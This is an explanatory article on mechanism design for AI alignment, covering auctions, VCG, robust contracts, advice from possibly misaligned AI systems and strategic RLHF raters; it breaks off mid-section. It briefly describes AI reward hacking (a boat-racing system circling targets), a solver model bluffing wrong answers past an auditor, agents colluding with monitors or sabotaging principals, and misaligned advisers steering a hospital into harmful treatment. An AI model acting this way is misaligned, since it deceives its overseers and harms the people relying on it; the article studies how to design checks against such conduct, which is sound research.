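# Mechanism design for robust AI systems: incentives for people, AI agents and the services between them

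## What is mechanism design, and where does AI come into it?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that deals with designing rules. Game theory usually takes a game as given and works out how people will play it. A mechanism designer starts with a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested participants, each acting on private information, will bring it about. Standard examples are auctions, elections, taxes and insurance contracts. In 1960 Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. He, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for the theory. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) gives everyday examples of the problem it addresses: insurers overstate their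 costs to raise the price, and people who would benefit from a joint project understate the benefit to reduce their share of the bill.

The same problem arises with AI systems. People who rate a chatbot's answers may have reasons to rate them dishonestly, and a company that sells access to a model knows more about what it is running than its customers do. A program that acts for its user may, after training, pursue something the user never asked for.

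### The parts of a mechanism

Suppose a research institute has one hour on a computing cluster to hand out, and three teams want it. The teams are the participants. Each knows what the hour is worth to it, but the institute does not. Economists call this private knowledge a participant's type; it can be a preference, as here, or a cost or an ability. The mechanism consists of what the teams may report, an outcome rule that determines who gets the hour based on those reports, and usually a payment rule that sets who pays what. The institute is the principal because it sets the rules. Economists call a party that acts on the principal's behalf an agent, which can be an employee, a firm or a computer program.

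To predict what participants will report, the designer needs some idea of what they want. The usual assumption is that a participant who gets outcome x and pays p has a net benefit of v(x) − p, where v(x) is how much the outcome is worth to them in money. In the 2007 textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Nisan calls such preferences quasilinear and considers them a fairly reasonable assumption in many circumstances. The assumption suits teams buying computing time, but its fit with a language model is less obvious because the model's "payment" may be only a number in a training run.

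An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Participants seldom know each other's types, so "better" usually means better on average, given what each believes about the others. A mechanism is incentive compatible if it is in each participant's interest to report honestly and to follow any instructions. Often this holds only if the others are honest too and everyone's beliefs are about right. Strategy-proofness is a stronger condition, under which honesty is best whatever the others do, so participants don't need beliefs about each other. The difference matters for AI systems because little is known about what they believe, or whether they can be said to have beliefs.

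### Why honesty wins in a second-price auction

The institute wants the hour to go to the team that values it most. Suppose three teams value it at 10, 8 and 5. If the institute asks the teams for their values and gives the hour away free, every team will name an enormous figure. If the winner has to pay its own bid, the team with value 10 gains nothing by bidding 10, because it would pay exactly what the hour is worth to it. It would like to bid just above 8, but it has to guess the figure to beat. If it guesses 7, the hour goes to the team with value 8.

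William Vickrey's solution, from 1961, was to let the highest bidder win and pay the second-highest bid. If every team bids honestly, the team with value 10 wins, pays 8 and comes out 2 ahead. Any other bid above 8 would get it the same hour at the same price, and any bid below 8 would lose it the hour and the gain. The teams with values 8 and 5 get nothing, but to win, either would have to bid more than 10 and then pay 10. The first would lose 2 and the second would lose 5.

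Nisan proves case by case that the same holds for any figures. A bid determines only whether the bidder wins, since another bidder's bid sets the price. A bidder who bids their true value therefore wins whenever the price is below what the item is worth to them and loses whenever it is above.

### Several items at once: the VCG mechanism

By the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves had extended Vickrey's idea to many kinds of joint decisions. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss its participation causes the others.

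Now suppose the institute has two computing slots. A and B each want one slot, which A values at 10 and B values at 7. C has a job that needs both, so it values the pair at 12 and a single slot at nothing. Giving A and B a slot each produces a total value of 17, while giving both to C produces 12, so A and B win.

A pays the amount by which A's presence reduces the total value the others get. Without A, the best use of the slots would be to give both to C, and the others would get 12 in total. With A, they get 7, all of it B's, so A pays 5. Without B, C would again get both slots, because C's 12 is more than the 10 that A alone could get from them. With B, the others get A's 10, so B pays 2. C pays nothing because C's presence doesn't change what the others get.

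| Bidder | Best total for the others without this bidder | What the others get in the chosen outcome | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 17 | 17 | 0 |

*Mechanism Design*, a set of lecture slides (Endriss, 2009), explains the Vickrey price as a discounted bid, where the winner pays its bid minus its own contribution to the total. The same calculation works here. A adds 5 to the total (17 instead of 12), so it pays 10 − 5 = 5. B also adds 5, so it pays 7 − 5 = 2.

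Each payment is also the lowest value that A or B could have reported and still won. If A had reported 6, A and B would still have beaten C by 13 to 12, and A would still have paid 5. If A had reported 4, C would have won and A would have missed a gain of 5. C could win the slots only by reporting a value above 17, and would then pay 17 for slots worth 12 to it.

To prove in general that lying cannot help a participant, let v be the participant's true value for an outcome, O the total value that the others report for it, and H the best total the others could have had without this participant. The participant pays H − O, so their net gain is v − (H − O), which equals v + O − H. The participant cannot influence H, so they do best when v + O is as large as possible. The mechanism chooses the outcome that maximises the participant's *reported* value plus O. If the report is honest, this is the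 outcome that maximises v + O, so a lie cannot lead to a better one for the participant. The slides of the 2008 version of Endriss's *Mechanism Design* add that the argument works for any H that does not depend on the participant's own report.

Under VCG, A and B win the pair for a total of 7, even though C was willing to pay 12 for it. The outcome with the greatest total value can also be very hard to compute when there are many items and combinations. The proof also assumes that each bidder uses only one name, which false-name bidding violates.

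### The revelation principle

According to the revelation principle, a mechanism in which participants report their types honestly can achieve whatever any other mechanism achieves in equilibrium. This holds even when the other mechanism has several rounds of bidding and room for bluffing.

The proof starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium of it, in which each participant follows a strategy that turns its type into moves. We then build a new mechanism in which participants report their types, and the mechanism works out the moves each strategy prescribes and applies the old rules to them. A participant who lies about its type is simply assigned the moves of some other type. It could have made those moves in the old game, and by the definition of equilibrium it would not have gained by doing so. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and the outcome is the same as before.

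A pay-your-bid auction illustrates the construction. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, each bids half their value in equilibrium. In the new mechanism, each bidder reports a value and the mechanism enters half of it as the bid. A bidder with value 8 may as well report 8, since the mechanism will then enter the equilibrium bid of 4.

Economists proved versions of the principle between 1973 and 1979. V. N. Burkov had already formulated a closely related "fair play principle" in Moscow in 1969. In *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, Novikov (2026) traces how researchers in the two traditions worked in parallel, at first without citing each other.

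Designers use the principle mainly to narrow a search. They need to examine only procedures in which honest reporting is an equilibrium, because if none of those reaches the goal, no procedure does. But the new mechanism may have other, worse equilibria, a problem that Maskin's work on implementation addresses. The designer also has to keep to the announced rules, or people have no reason to reveal their private information.

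### Two things no mechanism can do

VCG depends on money to measure how much people care and to compensate those who give way. Voting normally has no equivalent. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a dictatorship is the only strategy-proof voting rule when participants may rank the outcomes in any order and at least three outcomes can each result from some set of reports. In a dictatorship, one fixed participant always gets their favourite outcome, and everybody else's report has no effect.

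Suppose nine people vote on drafts X, Y and Z of a chatbot policy. The draft with the most votes wins, and ties go to X. Four people vote for X and four for Y. The ninth likes Z best, then Y, then X. If the ninth person votes honestly for Z, X wins the tie, which is their worst result. They do better by voting for Y, which then wins. Cleverer counting methods change when this problem occurs but don't remove it. Nisan derives the theorem from Kenneth Arrow's earlier result on collective rankings. He uses a strategy-proof rule to rank all the outcomes, comparing each pair by moving both to the top of everyone's list and seeing which one the rule picks. If the rule were not a dictatorship, this ranking would have a combination of properties that Arrow had shown to be impossible.

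Relaxing the theorem's conditions offers ways around it. With only two outcomes, majority voting is strategy-proof. If people's rankings follow a known pattern, good rules may exist, and if people can pay one another, the VCG mechanism is available. Nisan presents the whole field as an attempt to escape this theorem by changing the model.

Payments do not solve every problem, however. Suppose a seller values her item at 4 and a buyer values it at 7, and each knows only their own value. Under VCG, both report honestly and trade. The buyer pays 4, the seller's loss, and the seller receives 7, the benefit to the buyer, so someone else has to supply the other 3. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when the possible values of buyer and seller overlap, no mechanism can make trade happen exactly when the buyer values the item more, leave both sides free to walk away, be incentive compatible,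 and do without an outside subsidy.

The loss can be calculated for an example used by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the sale of a piano whose value to the buyer and to the seller is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The seller has reason to ask for more than the piano is worth to them, and the buyer has reason to offer less. In the best equilibrium with simple linear strategies, a seller with value x asks 2x/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value y offers 2y/3 + 1/12, so they trade only if y exceeds x by at least 1/4. As a result, 7 in every 16 worthwhile trades don't happen, but these are the least valuable ones, and the remaining trades achieve about 84% of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism does better on average in this setting. More skilled bargainers wouldn't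 help, because the theorem already assumes that both sides are perfectly rational. The same limit applies to two AI agents bargaining for their users over a single item, as long as each keeps its user's valuation private.

### The places an AI system can occupy

An AI system can play several roles in this scheme, and which parties could gain from misbehaving depends on the role.

Sometimes the system learns from the participants. Developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards answers that people rate more highly. The raters are the participants, their real opinions are their types, and the training procedure is the outcome rule. Incentives matter here even if the model has no interests of its own, because a rater may want to pull it towards a personal opinion. Since nobody charges raters for their influence, the problem looks much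 like voting.

A company may instead sell the system as a service, in which case the concern is the seller's behavior. The customer sees an answer, but not which model produced it or how much computation it took. This is moral hazard, where the principal (here, the customer) sees only an imperfect sign of what the agent (the seller) does.

The AI system can also be the agent that needs governing. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the designer's stated reward and real wishes differ. This is its answer to the objection that employees have wishes of their own and must be paid to set them aside, whereas an AI system has whatever goal its designer gave it. OpenAI, for example, once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race. Once training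 has started on such a reward, the system and the designer are in effect playing a game against each other. The paper calls this behaviour "weakly strategic" and reserves "strongly strategic" for systems that would manipulate people or rewrite their own rewards.

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to two models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers. They assume that training leaves the solver with some gain from a persuasive wrong answer. The figures below are illustrative, but the formulas come from the paper. If that gain is 1 and the solver loses 4 when caught, it is indifferent between honest work and bluffing when the auditor checks a quarter of the time. If the auditor gains 4 for a catch, loses 1 for every check and loses another 1 for a false alarm, it is indifferent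 about checking when the solver behaves well 60% of the time. These two frequencies form the equilibrium. A heavier penalty for the solver reduces checking without improving its behaviour. If the penalty doubles to 8, the auditor checks only one time in eight, and the solver still behaves well only 60% of the time.

Training does not in general settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues added a third component that adjusted both models' rewards during training. In coding tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, they report 52% fewer hallucinations (plausible but incorrect answers) than with their best baselines. On a separate coding benchmark, the reduction was 32% compared with a fixed reward. These results come from one small model on tasks where wrong answers are fairly easy to recognise, so they provide little evidence about more ambitious systems.

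An AI system acting for a person takes part in a mechanism that others have built. One such mechanism, *deferred acceptance*, pairs the two sides of a market according to their rankings of each other. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compares central procedures like this with markets in which language-model agents simply negotiate. Economists have tested such procedures on people. Language models may follow formal instructions more consistently than people do, but their choices can also shift with the wording of a prompt, so theorems about rational participants do not establish how these agents will behave.

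Lastly, an AI system can run the mechanism. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) has one language model act as designer for several others that play a game. The designer reads what the players have seen and can add a rule to their instructions or change how many rounds of talk they get. The paper describes the approach as bare-bones. Classical theory assumes the designer sets the rules and commits to them, so it is unclear whether a model that rewrites them between rounds counts as a designer in that sense.

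### How the proposal developed

The idea that AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want, belongs to this branch of economics is fairly recent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made an early case for it in 2018 by comparing reward functions to contracts. They argued that neither can cover every contingency, so misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. A worker hired to carry boxes will walk round a vase that the contract never mentions, because law and custom fill the gap, but a robot rewarded per box has no such guidance. Four years later there was still little work on the subject. Hudson (2022), in *Announcing*, an invitation to an online reading group on mechanism design for AI safety, blamed a lack of people who knew both fields and a lack of problems ready to work on. The group's first reading was the 2018 paper. Zhang, Bai and colleagues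 (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, proposed treating incentive compatibility as a distinct alignment problem, though their main example was two greedy agents sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses first. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then made the subject a research priority. Its *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists questions such as whether safety mechanisms can survive actions that the designer never thought of, and how to stop AI agents from colluding with the systems that monitor them. Full formal treatments arrived in 2026. Besides the solver and auditor of Agarwal and colleagues, *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) models an AI agent whose reported confidence helps decide how much autonomy it gets. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, present a general theory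 of agents whose aims and abilities are both unknown. That paper was partly funded by AISI and is still labelled "preliminary".

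## How can rules hold when the designer knows little about the participants?

The pay-your-bid auction in the last section relied on each bidder knowing how likely each of the other's possible values was, knowing that the other knew this too, and so on. It also relied on the designer knowing all this. In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson objected that theorists freely assume such knowledge although no real auctioneer has it. He accepted that everyone can know the rules of an auction, but doubted that everyone knows the probabilities one bidder attaches to another's tastes or information. He expected game theory to become useful in practice only as theorists relied less on such shared knowledge.

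In mechanism design, "robust" can refer to protection against any of three problems. The designer may not know what participants believe about one another, or may not know everything they can do. Participants may also fail to do what is best for them by mistake, even when the designer has everything else right. Rules that guard against one of these problems may not protect against the others at all.

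### Whatever the participants believe

Suppose the two bidders' values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and each plans to bid half its value. If the bidder with value 8 comes to believe that its rival's value lies between 0 and 4, it expects no bid above 2 and bids 2 itself. The rival, whose value is actually 6, still holds the original beliefs, bids 3 and wins. Both bidders reasoned soundly from their beliefs, but the item went to the one who values it less. Having the mechanism halve reported values doesn't help, because the first bidder will report 4, which produces the same bid of 2. The revelation principle guarantees an honest equilibrium only for the beliefs that the designer assumed.

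In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) asked what a designer can achieve if the rules have to work whatever the participants believe. In their model, a participant's type combines private knowledge about what the outcomes are worth (the payoff type) with beliefs about the others' payoff types, beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on. Bergemann and Morris allow all such types, whereas ordinary theory allows only a narrow selection.

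Requiring rules to work whatever participants believe about one another is often equivalent to requiring *ex post incentive compatibility*. This means that honest reporting is best for each participant for every combination of the others' payoff types, provided that the others report honestly. If everyone's information came out afterwards, nobody would wish they had lied. A mechanism with this property works for every belief, because a strategy that is best in each possible case is also best on average, however a participant weighs the cases. Conversely, rules that work for every belief must work for a participant who is certain of the others' payoff types. Honesty must therefore be best against that combination, and the same argument applies to every other combination.

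The two requirements are equivalent when the designer wants one definite outcome for each combination of payoff types, or when preferences are quasilinear and the designer can set payments freely. The equivalence can fail when several outcomes are acceptable or when payments have to balance. The mechanism can then choose different outcomes or payments for people with different beliefs, so the argument from certainty no longer determines a single rule.

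Ex post incentive compatibility is the same as strategy-proofness for the teams bidding for computing time, since each team knows what the hour is worth to it. The two differ when one participant's information affects another's valuation. Suppose two firms each test a different sample of a dataset before bidding for it, and the dataset's value to each firm is its own test score plus half the other's. With scores of 8 and 6, the dataset is worth 11 to the first firm and 10 to the second. The firm that reports the higher score wins and pays what the dataset would be worth to it if its own score equalled the loser's reported score. If both firms are honest, the first pays 6 + 3 = 9 and gains 2. The second could win only by reporting more than 8, and would then pay 12 for something worth 10. Each firm therefore does best to be honest if the other is honest. But if the second firm reports 7.5,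 an honest first firm wins and pays 11.25 for a dataset worth 11, so the rule is ex post incentive compatible but not strategy-proof.

Designing a rule without relying on beliefs about the participants limits what it can achieve. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published a way of making efficient joint decisions with payments that sum to zero. Each participant receives the benefit that its report should, on average, bring to the others, and the participants fund these payments among themselves. The average depends on beliefs that everyone shares, so if the designer gets those wrong, participants may no longer have a reason to be honest. VCG needs no beliefs, but its payments generally don't sum to zero. In 2006 Philippe Jehiel and three co-authors proved a much stricter limit for cases where each participant's information has several dimensions and affects the others'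 valuations. Apart from special cases, a rule without lotteries is then ex post incentive compatible only if it picks the same outcome whatever anyone reports.

A designer who is free to use participants' beliefs can sometimes benefit from doing so. In an earlier version of *Robust Mechanism Design*, Morris and Bergemann (2004) show that with quasilinear preferences and a rich enough set of types, the designer can get participants to reveal their beliefs in full. The rules then only have to deter each participant from claiming to be a type with the same beliefs but a different payoff type.

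None of this removes bad equilibria. In *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, Bergemann and Morris (2009) also require the right outcome to follow when participants do no more than discard reports that can't be worth making, then discard any that stop being worth making once the others have done the same, and so on. Meeting this requirement takes a strict form of ex post incentive compatibility and a "contraction property", which limits how strongly one participant's valuation may depend on what the others know.

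### Paying an agent with unknown options

So far the designer has known what participants can do, since they only send reports. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) drops that assumption for moral hazard, where the principal can't see what the agent does and so pays it according to its output. She knows some of the agent's possible actions, but there may be others, and she has no idea how likely they are, so she judges each contract by the worst it could bring her. Both sides care only about their average payoffs. Neither pay nor output can fall below zero.

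Suppose the principal knows of only one action the agent can take, which yields 100 on average and costs the agent 25 in effort, and she offers the agent half the output. The known action would leave the agent with 50 − 25 = 25. The agent may have a better option, but it won't choose one that leaves it with less than 25 on average, so its pay must average at least 25. The principal keeps as much as she pays out, so she also gets at least 25 on average. She can't count on more, because the agent might have an action that takes no effort and yields just over 50, which it would prefer.

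Let the share be s, the known yield y and the cost c. The agent can secure sy − c. For each unit she pays, the principal keeps (1 − s)/s, so her guarantee is (1 − s)/s × (sy − c), which equals y + c − (sy + c/s). The guarantee is largest when the sum in brackets is smallest. The product of its two terms is always cy, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. So sy = c/s, which gives s = √(c/y) and a guarantee of (√y − √c)². With a yield of 100 and a cost of 25, the best share is √(25/100) = 1/2 and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = 25. A share of 40% would guarantee 22.5, and a share of 60% about 23.3.

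The principal gives up some possible profit by being cautious. If she were sure the agent had no other options, she could offer it a quarter of the output, which would just cover its costs, and keep 75. But a quarter share guarantees her nothing, because the agent would be equally happy to do nothing.

Carroll's main theorem is that no other contract, however elaborate, guarantees the principal more than the best share does. Suppose the principal instead pays a bonus of 50 whenever output reaches 80, and the known action always yields 100. The agent can still secure 25 with that action. But it may also have a costless action that yields 80 just over half the time and nothing otherwise. The agent would choose this action because it earns slightly more than 25 on average, leaving the principal with an average of about 15.

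The general proof uses a graph with output on one axis and pay on the other. Each action the agent might take is a point showing its average output and average pay, and these points can lie anywhere in the area spanned by the contract's curve. The agent rejects any action that would earn it less than it can already secure. Of the remaining points, the worst for the principal lies on the edge of the area, and Carroll draws a straight line that touches the area there. A contract that follows this line pays at least as much as the old one at every level of output, so the agent can secure at least as much as before, and the principal's guarantee is no lower. Removing any fixed payment improves the contract further and leaves only a share of output.

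Letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts doesn't raise the guarantee. Drawing the agent's share at random can raise it, because no single set of hidden actions is worst for every share. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* proves that the gain can be arbitrarily large and that every contract in the draw can still be linear.

### When an unforeseen action can do serious harm

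Carroll measures output from its lowest possible level, which he sets at zero. Suppose instead that output can be negative, and the principal still offers the agent half of it, but pay can't fall below zero. The agent also has a costless action, unknown to the principal, that yields 200 or −1,000 with equal chance. The agent would get 100 or nothing from this gamble, an average of 50. That is twice what it would get from the known action, so it gambles. The principal gets 100 or −1,000, an average of −450.

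The figures are invented, but they illustrate a gap that AISI names as an open question. Carroll's result assumes that the agent can't do anything that could severely harm the principal, such as corporate sabotage. AISI doesn't want to assume this when the agent is an AI system, and asks what the best mechanism would be when lowering the probability of harm also makes the system less useful.

Carroll adjusts for negative output by having the principal pay the agent a share of everything above the worst possible result. If the principal knows that nothing worse than −1,000 can happen, the known action counts as yielding 1,100, and the best share falls to about 15%. The agent now turns down the gamble, which would earn it about 90 on average, against 141 after costs from the known action. But the agent would earn about 151 for producing nothing, and the principal's guarantee is roughly −207,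 so she would do better not to hire it. If the floor were −10,000, the guarantee would be about −880.

The difficulty comes from limited liability. An agent that could bear losses could buy the output in advance for 75 and keep whatever it produced. The principal would receive 75 in every case, and the gamble would cost the agent 400 on average. In training, a developer can make a model's reward as low as it likes, so limited liability may not be a constraint there, but a deployed AI agent usually has nothing of its own to lose. Carroll also warns that his model doesn't suit agents that could benefit greatly from undesirable actions, such as one able to steal the whole output.

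The 2026 theory of Bergemann and colleagues seems to be the nearest reply so far, but it is only partial. Their designer can in effect forbid an action by attaching an unlimited penalty to it, which would deal with the gamble if somebody had thought to list it. But the model assumes that the full set of possible actions is finite and known, and that the designer is unsure only which of them a particular agent can carry out. Their designer also assigns probabilities to the agent's possible aims and abilities, whereas Carroll's principal has no probabilities for what she doesn't know.

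*Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) uses no such probabilities, and controls what a biased agent may choose instead of what it earns. Under certain conditions, the principal can let the agent choose what it prefers in situations where the two disagree only slightly, without lowering her worst-case payoff. But the paper takes the size of the disagreement in each situation as given, so it doesn't cover unforeseen sabotage.

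### Taking advice from a system that may be misaligned

Another response is to limit an AI system's influence over decisions. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that, when a system's values differ from the user's and both face the same mix of problems, handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment. Handing over some kinds of problem can make sense with only moderate alignment, if the system is sufficiently more accurate than the user or can do more.

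*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies how much information to give such a system. Suppose a hospital knows that a risky treatment helps 40% of patients. Treating one of them counts as +1 and treating anyone else counts as −1. The hospital gives the AI system an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the attribute relates to success. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who benefit, the system reports this, and the hospital averages 0.4 per patient by treating them. But the system could instead claim that nobody in the smaller group benefits and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the claim agrees with the hospital's records. The hospital then treats the whole larger group, helps nobody and averages −0.6, whereas treating no one would have scored zero.

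One remedy is to supply only attributes that pick out small groups. If 25% of patients benefit from treatment and the attribute separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, a misaligned system can cause at most that 1% to be wrongly treated. It can't persuade the hospital to treat the 99%, because only about a quarter of them could benefit.

In the revised *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) add a second control, in which the hospital fixes how many patients in each group receive treatment and the system chooses which ones. In one example, the treatment helps 4 in 9 patients, and the hospital weights the worst case by 5/8 and the best by 3/8. If the hospital treats 4 in 9 patients and does not limit what the inputs can reveal, the result lies between −4/9 and 4/9. The weighted score is −1/9, so the hospital would do better to exclude the system.

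Suppose instead that the hospital limits the inputs so that they can never show that a patient's chance of benefiting is below 1/3, and treats only 1 patient in 6. At best, everyone it treats benefits, for a score of 1/6. At worst, a third of them do, for a score of −1/18. The weighted score is now 1/36, the best this hospital can achieve. With this restriction, the inputs can prove that treatment would help someone, but never that it wouldn't. For a group in which treatment usually helps, the best restriction instead lets the inputs prove that treatment wouldn't help someone, but never that it would.

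When there are several groups, the hospital should rely on the system first in those whose success rate is closest to one half. If the success rates are 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10, a hospital that grows more worried about the worst case withdraws the system from the 1/10 group first and from the 4/9 group last. The limit on inputs is awkward in practice because the hospital has to know how much a scan or a set of notes could reveal about who benefits, yet the model assumes that the hospital doesn't know how these inputs relate to outcomes.

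Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, leave the decision with a person who has her own evidence. With some known probability, the AI adviser reports its honest estimate. Otherwise it may report anything. The person wants the rule for using these reports that gives the best average outcome in the worst case. They prove that the best rule always has a *trust region*, a range of reports that she accepts at face value. She replaces any report outside it with the closest one inside, where "closest" depends on what is at stake. In either case, she then combines the result with her own evidence as usual.

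Their example is a doctor deciding whether to order more tests for a patient who is as likely to be sick as healthy. Both kinds of error are equally bad, and the doctor's and the adviser's estimates are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the adviser is honest with probability a > 1/2, the trust region is centered on 1/2 and its lower end is (√((1 − a)(1 + 2a)) − (1 − a)) / 2a.

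| Probability that the adviser is honest | Estimates the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None: she ignores the adviser |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Suppose the adviser is honest with probability 75% and reports a 95% chance that the patient is sick, while the doctor's own examination suggests 30%. If she took the report at face value, she would combine the two into an 89% chance and order the tests. Under the rule, she treats the report as 64%, arrives at about 43% and doesn't order them. The rule discounts extreme reports because an honest adviser rarely has one to make, whereas a dishonest adviser would make them all the time if they swayed the doctor more.

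When there are more than two possibilities, advice can be useful even if the adviser is honest much less often. Suppose there are ten equally likely diagnoses and the adviser knows the right one. If the adviser is honest exactly one time in ten and otherwise names a wrong diagnosis at random, its reports are worthless, because every diagnosis is equally likely to be named whatever the truth is. If it is honest more often than that, no dishonest strategy can make its reports worthless. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N possible states, this threshold always lies between 1/N and 1/2.

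When someone with no evidence of her own faces a simple yes-or-no decision, the best rule is generally to trust every report from her adviser or none. If saying yes would gain three times as much in the good cases as it would lose in the bad ones, she should trust the reports only if the adviser is honest more than three quarters of the time.

All these rules require knowing the probability that the adviser is honest. Nobody can currently measure that for an AI system, so Wilson's objection applies here too.

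### Allowing for mistakes

These models of AI advice are designed for the worst possible adviser, but many AI failures are ordinary errors. Fudenberg and Liang point out that more information usually improves an inaccurate system's decisions, while a misaligned system can use it to choose whom to harm. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) makes a similar comparison for a program that learns from an expert's results. If the expert usually takes the best action but sometimes slips, the program still learns the truth, only more slowly, whereas an adversarial expert can steer it towards false beliefs. Guarding against malice can therefore mean discarding useful advice. For example, Dworczak and Smolin's doctor ignores an adviser that is honest half the time, even if its other reports are random noise and its advice would still be informative.

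The guarantees for auctions and contracts assume that participants make no mistakes. In Carroll's example, the principal can count on 25 only because the agent picks whatever is best for it. If the agent misjudges its options and produces nothing, the principal gets nothing. In a second-price auction, a team that bids too much by mistake can win and pay more than the item is worth to it.

Carroll mentions two lines of research that assume less. In one, the designer supposes only that participants avoid strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The other allows for the designer's model of the situation being slightly wrong. Economists have designed obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, in which even a participant who reasons poorly can see that honesty is best. It is unclear which mistakes a designer should expect from a capable AI system. According to AISI,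 current predictions of how such systems will behave combine extrapolation from existing AI models with calculations of optimal play, with or without limits on computing power. AISI asks whether behavioural economics, the study of how people actually choose, would lead to different predictions.

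## How can a system that learns from people cope with people who try to steer it?

Nobody can write down in advance everything that makes a chatbot's answer good, so the company that trains it asks people. In RLHF, a rater sees a question with two of the chatbot's answers and picks the better one. The company uses many such comparisons to build a reward model, a program that scores answers and tends to give higher scores to the ones raters preferred. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

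A common way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It assumes that a rater who values one answer at a and the other at b picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). The probability is 50% if a and b are equal, 73% if a is 1 higher, and 98% if a is 4 higher. The company infers the values from the choices, so it treats more consistent choices as stronger preferences. A rater who picks the politer answer 98% of the time appears to care about politeness four times as much as one who picks it 73% of the time.

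A rater who cares how the finished chatbot will talk about a political party can consistently pick whichever answer flatters that party, even when it is the worse answer. A rater who works only for the pay has no reason to do this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists ideology, inattention and strategy as reasons ratings may be unreliable. It isn't clear how often raters try to steer chatbots this way. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, say that such steering is not a major issue for today's chatbots, but expect it to matter more as AI systems make decisions that people openly fight over.

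### Averages reward exaggeration

Suppose five raters each report how cautious a chatbot should be, and the levels they want are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9. If the company uses the mean, honest reports give 5.8. The rater who wants 9 can raise the mean to 9 by reporting 25. If the company uses the median, which is the middle report, the result is 5 whether this rater reports 9, 25 or any higher number.

Limiting reports to a scale from 0 to 10 doesn't make raters report honestly when the company uses the mean. The raters who want 6 and 9 will both report 10, the one who wants 4 will report 0, and the two who want 5 can each report 2.5. The mean is then 5, and no rater can do better by changing only their own report. The company gets the same result as it would with the median, but all five reports are false, and the raters had to work out what the others wanted.

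Under the median, raters don't need to know anything about the others to choose their best report. The rater who wants 4 wants a lower result, but any report below 5 leaves the median at 5, and a report above 5 can only raise it. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a general test for rules like this, based on 1990 work by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. A rule is strategy-proof if each participant in effect has a menu that depends only on the others' reports, and gets their favourite item on it. Under the median, the menu for the rater who wants 9 has one item, 5. The menu for each rater who wants 5 runs from 5 to 6, and they get 5. Under the mean, every rater's menu includes every level, but an honest rater doesn't get their favourite.

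The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out the median here because the theorem assumes that participants may rank the outcomes in any order. Each rater has one favourite level and likes other levels less the further they lie from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. With three levels of caution (low, medium and high), there are six possible rankings, but single-peaked preferences exclude the two that put medium last. In 1980 Hervé Moulin showed that medians, including ones that add some fixed votes to the participants' own, are strategy-proof for such preferences.

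### What one dishonest rater can do

Chatbots vary in many more ways than caution, and a single median can't cover them all. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* and other recent work treat each comparison in reward learning as a vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell found that ordinary RLHF implicitly uses a voting rule called the Borda count (cited in Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the answer with the most wins gets the highest score.

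Suppose three raters rank four answers, and an answer gets one point each time a rater places it above another answer. Two raters prefer the order X, Y, Z, W, and the third prefers Y, X, Z, W. If all three report their true preferences, X wins with 8 points to Y's 7. If the third rater instead ranks X last, X drops to 6 points and Y wins with 7.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can also manipulate two methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately. In their model, each answer has a score for each of several features, such as accuracy and friendliness. The answer's value to a rater is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the weight the rater gives that feature.

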